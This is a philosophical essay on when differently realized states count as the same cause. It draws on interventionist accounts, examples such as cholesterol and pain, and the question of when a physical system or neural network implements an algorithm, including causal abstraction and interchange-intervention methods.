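$$\text{SPEC} = \frac{H(E) - H(E\mid C)}{H(E)} .$$

In the first monkey, the intention and the firing pattern both score 1. In the second, the pattern still scores 1, but the intention scores only about 0.31. The intention can never score higher than the pattern, because it makes a difference to the reach only through its realizers. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that a mental state has no causal power beyond that of its realizer, and that we can learn at most as much from a psychological explanation as from a neural one about what would have happened under other conditions.

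List and Menzies could accept these figures, since they claimed that the firing pattern includes details that make no difference, not that an intention gives more control than the pattern does. In the first monkey, once we know the intention, we learn nothing more about the reach from knowing which pattern realized it (Woodward calls this kind of irrelevance "conditional"). List and Menzies conclude from this that the pattern was not the cause, while Woodward concludes only that we may leave the pattern out.

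## When a shared effect justifies calling different states the same

Lightning and a lit match can both burn down a house, but nobody concludes that they realize the same state. Yet when a monkey's varied patterns of neural firing all lead to the same reach, it seems natural to say that the monkey had the same intention each time. Something besides the shared effect must explain why we group the firing patterns but not lightning and the match.

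### Many causes or many realizers

In *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, Ross (2020) uses the term "causal heterogeneity" for cases where instances of the same effect have completely different causes. Biologists often find this in genetics, where any one of several gene variants can be enough to produce the same trait.

An effect with many causes is different from a cause with many realizers. Causes come before their effects, whereas a realizer makes up a state when the state occurs. In Ross's main example, smoking causes lung cancer, and different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, each of which can cause the disease. On Ross's account, smoking therefore has several realizers, and lung cancer has several causes.

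Ross uses the example against Elliott Sober, who thought that lower-level detail might bore us but could never make an explanation worse. That may be true of a single patient. But suppose, to invent some numbers, that 100 smokers get lung cancer, 50 of them from carcinogen A, 30 from B and 20 from C. Taking A out of every cigarette would prevent 50 cases, while persuading everyone not to smoke would prevent all 100. If we want to explain the disease in the whole population, citing A explains too little, while smoking has what Ross calls broader scope.

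Broad scope is easy to get, though, by joining causes with "or". Franklin-Hall's disjunctive cause, that the pigeon Sophie sees a red target, is tickled or has her brain stimulated, has broader scope than any of its parts. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, replies that this disjunction confuses several variables with several values of one variable. A cannonball can't have a mass of 10 kg and 20 kg at once, so those are two values of a single variable. But an experimenter can show Sophie a red target and tickle her, or do either without the other, so color and tickling are separate variables. A blindfold would stop the target from affecting her but leave the tickling just as effective. Someone who treated the two as a single cause, "red or tickled", could not predict this difference.

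By that standard, Ross's carcinogens look more like separate causes than alternative realizers. One cigarette can contain both A and B, and a person whose cigarette contained neither would still be smoking. Ross's point about scope still holds, because giving up smoking removes all the carcinogens together, but it doesn't follow that they are the same state of anything. Shades of red are better candidates for alternative realizers, since a disk can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, and so are firing patterns, since a group of neurons has only one at a time.

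Requiring that the grouped states can't occur together rules out grouping lightning with matches, which can start a fire together, but it doesn't rule out every bad grouping. Jade meets this condition because no piece can be both entirely jadeite and entirely nephrite, but Kim still doubted that jade was a useful kind.

### Changing the realizer while the kind stays fixed

Woodward's further requirement, conditional irrelevance, is about what happens when we change the realizer and nothing else. Let X be the higher-level variable, let Y be a variable whose values are the realizers of X, and let E be an effect. Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if:

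1. Some interventions on X change E.
2. Some interventions on Y change E.
3. Once an intervention has fixed X at a value, no further intervention on Y that is consistent with that value changes E.

In the monkey's case, the test would be to switch firing patterns while holding each intention fixed.

The second condition excludes details that never mattered. In *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), a set of comments on a book by the philosopher Robert Batterman, Woodward points out that Newton's theory of gravity applies equally to masses of every color. Nobody had reason to think color affected gravity, so it would be odd to call this a discovery about realizers.

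We can also write the third condition as a formula. Let $r(y)$ be the higher-level value that $y$ realizes, and let $E(y)$ be the effect we get by setting Y to $y$. For any two realizers $y$ and $y'$,

$$r(y) = r(y') \;\Rightarrow\; E(y) = E(y') .$$

If this holds, there is a function $g$ such that $E(y) = g(r(y))$. Someone who knows X and $g$ can then predict E as well as someone who knows every detail of Y. (Like Woodward, this assumes a deterministic system.)

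Multiple realizability is far weaker, since it requires only that some value of X have two different realizers. Woodward's 2023 comments illustrate the difference with a science fiction example. Suppose that everyday psychology, which explains what people do by their beliefs and desires, is true of humans only when their brains are in one very specific condition, and of Martians only when their silicon brains are in another. Everyday psychology would have two realizers, but almost any change to either brain would make its predictions fail, so psychologists would have to keep checking the brain's physical condition.

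Woodward's requirement also differs from realization-insensitivity as List and Menzies define it. Their definition covers only the closest situations in which the state has another realizer, which is why Jäger's box with one crimson disk and one blue one was a problem for it. Woodward's requirement covers every realizer we could bring about, including a scarlet disk shown to Sophie, whether or not the box contains one.

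Few systems satisfy the third condition perfectly. If we fix the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas, almost every arrangement of its molecules gives the same large-scale behavior, but some extremely rare ones don't. Woodward accepts "almost irrelevance" of this sort. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observed that without it, anyone modeling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks.

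### Two ways to have a total cholesterol of 200

The third condition can fail without anybody noticing. Spirtes and Scheines show this with the example of cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their example, researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, but the total is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person's risk score is LDL minus HDL. Someone with an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50 has the same total cholesterol, 200, as someone with 100 of each, but the first person's risk is 100 and the second's is 0. A doctor who recommends "a total of 200" has therefore not said enough for anyone to predict the resulting risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because setting the total does not fix the level of each underlying cause.

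A laboratory test that measures only the total reads 200 for both people. They are in the same state with respect to the test result, but not with respect to the effect on their hearts. It makes no sense to ask whether they are *really* in the same state without specifying an effect.

Spirtes and Scheines use probabilities, which are also hypothetical. In their model, each substance is either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium if one is high and the other low. They give two versions of how heart disease depends on the two substances and add a second illness, Disease 1, that depends only on HDL.

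| How the total comes to be medium | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version | Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High HDL, low LDL | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Low HDL, high LDL | 80% | 30% | 20% |

In the first version, ordinary statistics would be misleading. If 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, then about 61% of those with a medium total have heart disease, but this figure averages two groups and matches the risk of neither. A randomized trial might also mislead. If everyone in the trial took a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL, the researchers would find a risk of 10%, and they could not tell from their data that another drug could produce the same total with a risk of 80%. Testing conditional irrelevance therefore requires at least two ways of producing the same higher-level state, however well researchers randomize the first.

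In the second version, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk of heart disease, so the total is enough to predict that risk. It is still not enough to predict Disease 1. The same intervention can have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another, so any claim of conditional irrelevance must always specify the effect.

The agreement between the two 30% figures is rather surprising. Methods for inferring causes from data usually assume that no variables are independent merely because of a numerical coincidence, and Spirtes and Scheines must relax this assumption to allow their second version. It is reasonable to want an explanation when very different realizers have exactly the same effect. For a gas, the explanation is averaging over an enormous number of molecules. For living things, Woodward's comments suggest that natural selection and learning favor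 arrangements that stay stable while their parts vary.

Psychologists and neuroscientists may also use variables that, like total cholesterol, mix different things together. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, asks whether extraversion is a mixture of several personality traits, and whether brain researchers have mixed regions with different functions when they cluster thousands of tiny regions into larger ones. A general rule might prevent such mixtures. *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?* proposes excluding variables that group together causal powers that are too different, without excluding every disjunctive variable. That seems sensible, but the rule can only be applied relative to a particular effect, because the two ways of reaching a total cholesterol of 200 are very different for the heart and no different for the laboratory test.

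### How many effects the states must share

One shared effect is usually not enough to justify calling two states the same. People wince when they injure themselves, and some also wince at a sour lemon. If wincing were the only effect that counted, tasting the lemon would be a way of being in pain. The fuller role that functionalists give to pain excludes the lemon eater, who has no injury and no wish to protect a damaged part of the body. A single shared effect is also very easy to produce, because for nearly any variable, however artificial, somebody could build a device that responds to it and nothing else, as with the cholesterol test.

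At the other extreme, we could demand that the states share every effect. Kim's second argument about mental kinds comes close to this. According to his causal inheritance principle, an instance of a mental property has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. He inferred that instances with different kinds of realizer have different powers and belong to different kinds. *Emergence Unscathed*, a reply to Kim, calls this last inference the most pivotal and most tendentious step.

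It does look too strong. A brass weight and an iron weight of one kilogram each will balance the same scale, although only the iron one sticks to a magnet. If we had to put them in different kinds for that reason, there could be no kind for things that weigh a kilogram. Woodward makes a similar complaint about Polger and Shapiro's treatment of the rewired ferrets. Oil and water obey the same equations of fluid flow, and it would be silly to deny this because they differ in viscosity, or in what happens to someone who drinks them. (Woodward takes Polger and Shapiro to require that realizers have exactly the same effects at every level. That seems unfair, since their recipe allows for ordinary variation within a kind.)

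The subset view of realization, which *The Subset View of Realization* examines critically, offers a more moderate standard. On this view, a realizer has all the causal powers of the state it realizes and usually some others. For example, balancing a scale is one of the powers of weighing a kilogram, while sticking to a magnet is an extra power of the iron. The view requires realizers of the same state to share all of that state's powers, but we still have to decide which powers those are.

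Adding effects to the profile has a price, which the invented cholesterol numbers make exact. If only the laboratory test matters, we can group people by the sum $S = \text{LDL} + \text{HDL}$. If only heart disease matters, we can group them by the difference $D = \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}$. If both matter, we need $S$ and $D$, but then

$$\text{LDL} = \frac{S + D}{2}, \qquad \text{HDL} = \frac{S - D}{2} .$$

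If the sum is 200 and the difference is 100, LDL must be 150 and HDL must be 50. With just these two effects, each higher-level state has only one realizer. Real systems have many more variables, so more groupings can remain, but each new effect either splits the groups or leaves them unchanged. Pain is therefore more likely to have varied realizers if we care only about a few broad effects, such as learning to avoid a hot stove, than if we also care about reaction times and the effects of particular drugs.

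### Whether findings carry over

A profile can contain only effects that we have thought of. Much of a kind's value is that it lets us predict effects we haven't thought of, and Kim's argument about jade was that varied realizers undermine such predictions. Klein's test, in *An ideal solution to disputes about multiply realized kinds*, is whether a discovery about one realizer should lead us to expect the same of the others.

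Brittleness shows how a shared effect can fail to make different states one kind. Brittle steel and brittle glass both break with little bending beforehand, but they have little else in common. A metallurgist who finds that absorbed hydrogen has made a piece of steel brittle learns nothing about why windows shatter.

Klein concludes that multiply realizable kinds are a problem for science, so he has to explain why scientists use so many terms that seem to apply to things regardless of what they are made of. He answers that many of these terms refer to idealized models. Physicists talk about perfectly rigid bodies, for example, without supposing that any exist. A model of such a body can help explain how both a steel beam and a wooden one behave, as long as each is close enough to rigid. The explanation doesn't require steel and wood to belong to a kind about which we can keep making discoveries.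 This account works well for rigidity but is less satisfying for pain, since we usually think that people are in pain, not that they come close to being in pain.

Klein's test is also less decisive than it seems, because the answer depends on the finding. Findings about hydrogen in steel don't carry over to glass, but a long crack weakens both materials, and engineers analyze them with related theories. Block made a similar point about pain, and Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, goes further and equates how natural a kind is with how far findings about it carry over.

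Klein's test is still needed alongside conditional irrelevance. If conditional irrelevance holds for *every* realizer of a state, a finding about the effect in question automatically carries over from one realizer to the others. But experimenters test only some of the realizers, and in Kim's example they had tested only jadeite.

To generalize beyond the realizers we have tested, we need a reason to think that the untested ones are similar in the relevant respects. In Woodward's example from physics, any theory of molecules with certain general features leads to the ideal gas law, so we can expect the law to hold for an untested gas that has those features. Godman, in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, gives a historical reason. If the members of a kind descend from a common source by copying, as cultural practices do, they may resemble one another in many respects even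 when their physical make-up varies.

### Partial autonomy

These requirements might seem too strict for any science outside physics. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, loosens Woodward's condition and restates it with probabilities. Suppose A is the fact that the water in a kettle boils, B is the fact that its temperature is 100°C, and $b$ is one exact arrangement of molecules that realizes B. Robertson's two requirements are

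$$P(A \mid b) > P(A) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(A \mid B, b) \approx P(A \mid B) .$$

The left-hand condition means that the molecules matter, because learning their exact arrangement makes boiling more likely. The right-hand condition means that they matter little or not at all once we know the temperature. When both conditions hold, Robertson says that A is autonomous from $b$ given B. In the first version of the heart disease example, medium total cholesterol fails the right-hand condition, because the probability of heart disease given a medium total is 61% but falls to 10% if we also learn that HDL is high.

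The approximation sign allows for exceptions. Robertson illustrates them with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. One pattern, the glider, travels diagonally at a quarter of the maximum speed. If we know where a glider is now, we can predict where it will be later and ignore the rest of the grid, unless a stray pattern is going to hit the glider and destroy it. Robertson calls the arrangements of the grid that contain such a pattern "deviant microstates".

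We can often restore an exact relation by stating background conditions, such as "as long as nothing hits the glider". Robertson imagines a gene that protects smokers from cancer. Smoking does not screen off the gene, but it may do so among people without it. The relation also doesn't have to be deterministic. If smokers with the same risk factors get cancer purely at random, no further detail would improve the prediction, and the right-hand requirement holds exactly.

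If we may add any background condition we like, we can justify any kind, a problem the kettle and glider examples don't show. Among people whose HDL is 50, a total cholesterol of 200 predicts the risk perfectly, but only because the condition leaves that total with one realizer. A background condition should exclude occasional exceptions and still leave a variety of realizers to compare.

Autonomy in this sense applies to particular facts, not to whole sciences. The migration of the European robin has an evolutionary explanation that doesn't involve the exact state of the birds' molecules. But Robertson notes that the mechanism robins use to navigate requires a quantum mechanical description. Robertson also separates autonomy from irreducibility, though Fodor had tied the two together. A physicist could derive the behavior of a gas from its molecules and thereby show which facts about the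 molecules we can ignore.

### An objection to functionalism

Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, argues that Woodward's conditions, far from supporting functionalism, count against it. One version of the argument runs:

1. A higher-level state causes an effect only if, once we fix the state, its realizers are irrelevant to that effect.
2. If functionalism is true, then humans, octopuses and cyborgs can all be in pain, with different realizers.
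3. If we replaced the realizer of a human's pain with a cyborg's, the human would probably not pull away from the source of the pain. A seizure or death would be more likely.
4. So, if functionalism is true, pain does not cause humans to pull away.

Functionalists can hardly accept the conclusion, since causing avoidance is part of how they define pain. Some higher-level states could meet Rellihan's requirement. For example, two gases at the same temperature can mix, and if they don't react with each other, a thermometer in the mixture will show no change. But nobody could swap the hearts of a mouse and an elephant, although both pump blood.

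The third premise looks vulnerable. Woodward's test permits only changes of realizer that leave the higher-level state in place. A cyborg's circuit placed in a human brain would not respond to injury or send signals that human muscles could use, so it would not play the role of pain. Rellihan anticipates this objection and suggests transplanting everything that gives the circuit its role. That would not work either, just as a mouse could not live with an elephant's entire circulatory system.

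By this stage, however, we are trying to turn one creature into another rather than varying one creature's pain. In comments from 2023, Woodward distinguishes two senses in which a generalization might hold whatever the details. It may hold as a single system moves through states it can actually be in, as an ideal gas does when its molecules collide. Or it may hold for systems of different kinds, such as gases and ferromagnets, even though no physical process turns a state of one into a state of the other. Swapping realizers tests the first claim well but hardly tests the second. Within one human brain, neurons die and new connections form while behavior stays fairly stable, so human pain may well come close to passing the swapping test.

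The first premise is also stronger than Woodward needs. He counts pain as a cause of avoidance if *some* intervention on pain changes avoidance, and surely one does. If pain failed the stricter test, we couldn't leave the neurons out of the explanation. Woodward expects such cases to be common, and thinks an explanation combining psychology with neurobiology would then be better than a purely psychological one.

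Rellihan bases another argument on Woodward's requirement that we be able to set a cause and its effect independently. If pain is by definition a state that causes avoidance, no intervention could produce pain while preventing avoidance. This counts against views on which pain is the state of having something that fills the role of causing avoidance. It doesn't count against Lewis's view that pain is the state that fills the role, since we can produce that state and block its usual effects.

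These replies let pain remain a cause within each species, but they don't show that human and octopus pain are the same state. To show that, the functionalist has to compare the two by a broader effect, such as avoidance of harm in general. Rellihan objects that this makes sameness too easy to establish, because we could equally say that hurricanes and fires share the effect of "floods or smoke". The comparison isn't quite fair, because we can recognize an octopus moving away from something harmful without knowing anything about its nerves, whereas floods and smoke have no common description apart from the list. But Rellihan is right that a broad label proves little by itself. Avoidance would have to pass something like Klein's test to justify calling the two pains the same state.

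### When the inference is good

A shared effect justifies calling differently realized states the same, for a given purpose, when:

- **The states are alternatives.** If they can occur together and we can block one without the other, as with the red target and the tickling, they are separate causes.
- **Changing the realizer leaves the effect alone.** Someone has to produce the same higher-level state in at least two ways. The drug trial shows why producing it in one way, however carefully, is not enough.
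- **The claim specifies its effects.** Two people with a medium total can have the same risk of heart disease and very different risks of Disease 1.
- **The profile is rich enough for the kind in question.** Wincing alone would make the taste of a lemon a pain, while demanding every effect would separate the brass weight from the iron one.
- **There is a reason to expect the same of untested realizers.** Without one, the evidence may be about jadeite alone.
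- **Any exceptions are limited, and excluding them leaves several realizers.** "Unless debris hits it" is a fair restriction on gliders. "Among people whose HDL is 50" removes the variation that the test was about.

The second condition is hardest to meet across species, because nobody can turn a human's pain into an octopus's and watch what happens. Researchers have to run separate experiments on each species and then argue that the results match. Whether they match depends heavily on how broadly the researchers describe the behavior.

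## When a physical system implements a given algorithm

Algorithms should be an easier case than pain, because engineers can inspect and alter every state of a computer. We might say that a cash register and a child run the same algorithm if each goes through states that correspond to the algorithm's steps. This definition depends on what "correspond" means. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on the obvious reading of the word, a rock runs every algorithm of a certain simple kind.

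### Putnam's rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument before criticizing it. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for what comes next. The simplest ones take no input, so each state determines its successor. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, and over seven steps it goes ABABABA. He considered an ordinary object, say a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07:

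1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven equal intervals. Let $s_1$ be the range of states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and so on up to $s_7$. By step 1, these ranges don't overlap.
3. Let $a$ be the state of being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and let $b$ be the state of being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$.
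4. The rock then goes through the states $abababa$. If we map $a$ to A and $b$ to B, this matches the automaton.
5. Given the rock's surroundings, the laws of physics determined each change, so its being in $a$ caused it to go into $b$, and the reverse.
6. So the rock implements the automaton, and the same method works for any other automaton without input.

If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds. Putnam concluded that computation can't be the basis of a theory of mind. For automata that take input, he claimed only that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements them. That is still awkward for functionalists, who think the states between input and output matter. Putnam's claim would make functionalism equivalent to behaviorism, the view that to have a mind is to be disposed to behave in certain ways.

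One could object that $a$ is an arbitrary list of unrelated conditions, much more so than jade. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

### Clocks, dials and memories

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from $a$ to $b$ however it came to be in $a$. A cold wind at 12:03 might have put it in a state outside all seven ranges. Step 5 hides this problem because it relies on information about the rock's surroundings during the *next* interval as well as the present one. An automaton's table also usually contains states that don't come up on a particular run, and Putnam's mapping gives them no physical counterparts. At best, the rock matches a trace, the sequence of states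 that the automaton goes through on one occasion. A videotape of someone's life also matches a trace, but it isn't a thinking thing. (Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of a program's run over a finite time.)

Putnam had dismissed counterfactuals because they seemed to depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds, as they do in List and Menzies's account of causes. Chalmers's version avoids this problem by requiring the transition to occur in all circumstances, or perhaps most, however much they differ from the actual ones.

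But Chalmers then shows that counterfactuals alone are not enough. Suppose one part of the rock, a clock, reliably goes through a series of distinct states, and another part, a dial, stays wherever someone sets it. The rock's states can then be written $[i,j]$, where $i$ is the clock state and $j$ is the dial setting. With the dial at 1, the states $[1,1]$, $[2,1]$, $[3,1]$ can stand for one run of the automaton. If that run leaves out some of the automaton's states, $[1,2]$, $[2,2]$, $[3,2]$ can stand for a run that starts from one of them, and so on. All the transitions are then reliable, including the ones that don't occur, so nearly any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

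Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that works out whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and a memory that records every input to the first machine, each history of inputs leaves it in a different state. If we then map each of those states to the state the prime-testing machine would be in after the same inputs, the first machine counts as testing for primes under that mapping.

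Chalmers's solution is to require structure within each state. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list $[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$, and the table gives each entry's next value for every combination of current entries and input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each entry corresponds to a separate region of the system and every combination of entries, including those that never occur, would lead to the right next state. Giving every region its own record of the inputs isn't enough to meet these conditions, because an entry's next value generally depends on the other entries.

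Someone could exploit Chalmers's definition by making every region record the previous contents of all the regions. With three regions, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about $5\times10^{47}$ times its original size. Chalmers was satisfied that no such system could exist in practice. But he admitted that even an impossibly large one didn't seem to run the algorithm, so his definition was missing something, possibly a requirement that one uniform mechanism produce each kind of transition.

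Chalmers's account also allows one system to implement several automata at once. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, treats this as a difficulty for the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind, since one system could then have several minds. Chalmers accepts this consequence. A computer can run two programs at once, and he would expect two minds if both were of the right sort.

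### Intervening on both levels

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's idea of mirrored causal structure precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start with a detailed model $L$, such as a neural network, and a simpler model $H$, such as an algorithm. Each is a set of variables with rules for computing some from others. An exact transformation consists of two maps. The first, $\tau$, takes states of $L$ to states of $H$. The second, $\omega$, takes interventions on $L$ to interventions on $H$. For every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

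$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}) .$$

$\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ stands for all the values that $L$ ends up with after the intervention. The equation requires that intervening on the network, letting it run and then translating the result (the left side) gives the same values as translating the intervention and then letting the algorithm run (the right side).

This condition implies conditional irrelevance. If two interventions on the network translate into the same intervention on the algorithm, their results must translate into the same state of the algorithm, so which realizer a variable has can't affect the algorithm's resulting state.

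*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation doesn't specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A *constructive* abstraction specifies this by assigning each variable in $H$ its own group of variables in $L$, with no overlap between groups, and leaving the rest of $L$ unassigned. These groups serve much the same purpose as Chalmers's separate regions.

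### Is a relation the same as another relation?

The usual test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study abstract thought in children and animals. Someone sees four items, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and has to say whether the answer to "does $a$ equal $b$?" matches the answer to "does $c$ equal $d$?" Chimpanzees can learn this if they first get some training with symbols, while pigeons have not succeeded. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

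$$B_1 = (a=b), \qquad B_2 = (c=d), \qquad \text{answer} = (B_1 = B_2) .$$

For the input (1,1,2,3), $B_1$ is true and $B_2$ is false, so the answer is false. For (4,5,6,6), $B_1$ is false. If we run the algorithm on (1,1,2,3) but replace $B_1$ with its value from (4,5,6,6), both comparisons are false, so the answer becomes true.

A network that implements this algorithm must respond to the matching change in the same way. Here is a small one, adapted from Geiger and colleagues, for whole numbers from 0 to 9. Its first layer computes

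$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(b-a),\quad h_3=\text{ReLU}(c-d),\quad h_4=\text{ReLU}(d-c),$$

and its later layers compute

$$y = \bigl|(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)\bigr| - 0.99\,(h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4) .$$

The network's output counts as "true" if $y$ is zero or less. We assign $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$. Each variable counts as true when the two values assigned to it are equal.

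For (1,1,2,3), the first layer's values are 0, 0, 0, 1, so $y$ is 0.01 and the answer is "false". The input (4,5,6,6) gives $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$. If we copy these two values into the first run, $y$ becomes −1.98 and the answer changes to "true", as the algorithm requires. If we instead copy $h_1 = 5$ and $h_2 = 0$ from (7,2,6,6), $y$ becomes −1.94 and the answer is again "true". Many pairs of values for $h_1$ and $h_2$ therefore realize "the first pair differs" in this network, and they all have the same effect on the answer.

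Copying values in this way is an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as patching, except that an explicit algorithm predicts the result. Researchers call the input that supplies the copied values the source, and the input whose run receives them the base. If $y^{N}_k$ is the network's answer on the $k$-th pair of inputs and $y^{A}_k$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, the interchange intervention accuracy over $n$ pairs is

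$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } y^{N}_k = y^{A}_k}{n} .$$

A score of 1 means that every tested swap had the predicted effect. On a true-or-false task, guessing would score about 0.5.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this score as a graded measure of faithfulness, which is useful because real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. But *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) argues that a single average doesn't show which inputs the algorithm describes well. Its method sorts inputs into groups by whether swaps between them work, then uses the failures to improve the proposed algorithm.

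### Looking for variables that no neuron holds

Networks that learn the task from examples are less neatly organized than the one above. Researchers looked for a group of neurons that held $B_1$ but didn't find one, because training had spread the information across many neurons. They could find it after rotating the activations, which means describing the same list of numbers along new axes.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search. The method applies a reversible map $\phi$, here a rotation, to the activations for the base and the source, copies a few coordinates from the source into the base, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to get back to ordinary activations. The network then continues from these activations. The method gradually adjusts $\phi$ so that the network's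 answers after swaps match the algorithm's.

It found perfect alignments with simple equality relations, and the representations of these relations could not be broken down into representations of the separate items. It also found a perfect alignment with lexical entailment, which holds when one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog", but that representation could be broken down into parts that represented the identities of the words. A perfect score for a variable may therefore not determine what the network is storing at a finer level of detail.

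The method trains the map to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm, so some of the agreement might come from the map rather than the network.

### Any network and any algorithm

A rotation can only mix a network's numbers in fixed proportions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any reversible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task then abstracts any network, as long as five assumptions hold:

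- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce any given output.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with its steps in the right order and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

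Roughly, because (1,1,2,3) has a unique activation, a complicated enough map can translate that activation into "$B_1$ is true" in the first coordinate and a record of everything else in the others. If someone changes the first coordinate to "$B_1$ is false", the inverse map must turn the new combination back into an activation. If no input produces that combination, the inverse map can send it to any unused activation that makes the network answer "true", and the third assumption ensures that such activations exist. The fifth assumption covers the case where nobody changes anything, because then $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ cancel out and the network gives its own answer.

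A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. On hierarchical equality, the non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly at every layer of a trained network. Rotations did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which on its own might suggest that the two comparisons are no longer there. More surprisingly, the most complex maps scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

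Sutter and colleagues got an even clearer result with Pythia, a family of language models, which they tested in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. In this second task, a model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learn the task, and the largest starts to learn it about 3,000 steps into training. Yet the non-linear maps achieved perfect scores on untrained models of every size.

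An untrained model violates the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these cases. They illustrate the point more vividly than the theorem does, because it is hard to believe that a model was using an algorithm for a task it couldn't do. However, an algorithm for the equality task that copies the first item and works out everything else at the end never scored much above 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the activations do seem to identify the first item.

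Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger version of Putnam's argument. As with Putnam's rock, somebody who already knows the algorithm decides what each physical state will stand for. But Putnam's mapping covered one run of the rock, while these maps also give the right results for swaps that nobody has made, so Chalmers's first objection doesn't apply. The theorem is more like Chalmers's lazy machine, because a network that loses no information has, in effect, a memory of its input, and what the algorithm would have done can be computed from that memory by the map.

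Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would block this, but it would also exclude the rotated variables that researchers find in trained networks. He suspected that the requirement was too strict, since a computer can move a variable around in its memory. But he also warned that allowing arbitrary mappings of the whole system would make the parts of an algorithm meaningless.

### Testing the map on new cases

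Geiger and colleagues concede that a network implements any algorithm that fits it under some reversible map, however contrived. Such a map gives us control over the network in principle, which is most of what their theory of causal explanation requires. But they hold that some true claims of implementation explain nothing.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that computes $D_1 = (a=b)$ and also computes the final answer, $D_2$, in one step from all four items $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. $D_1$ has no influence on anything. Still, when the circuit runs normally, we can find out whether $c$ equals $d$ by checking whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$. We can therefore redescribe the circuit as computing two comparisons and then comparing the results. To change the first comparison under this description, though, we would have to set $D_1$ by hand and also rewrite the rule for $D_2$. Many people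 feel that the circuit isn't really using the two-step algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues think this feeling is about good explanation.

In their view, a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in situations we haven't examined. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces. If she is using the two-step algorithm, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, we would conclude that she hadn't learned sameness in general. This is Klein's test applied to algorithms, since we are checking whether a finding about some cases carries over to others.

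Evidence suggests that the test can detect contrived maps. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments by Huang and others (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

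But the result of this test depends on how new the cases are. The non-linear maps did work on new sentences as long as the names were familiar. A map can also fail on cases that the network handles well, which is evidence against the map but little evidence about the network. And a network that has only memorized its answers may still have inner workings worth describing, even though the description won't extend to new inputs. Geiger and colleagues would say that the right test depends on what we want to explain. That is reasonable, but it makes the bare question of whether two systems implement the same algorithm uninformative, since on their definition the answer is nearly always yes.

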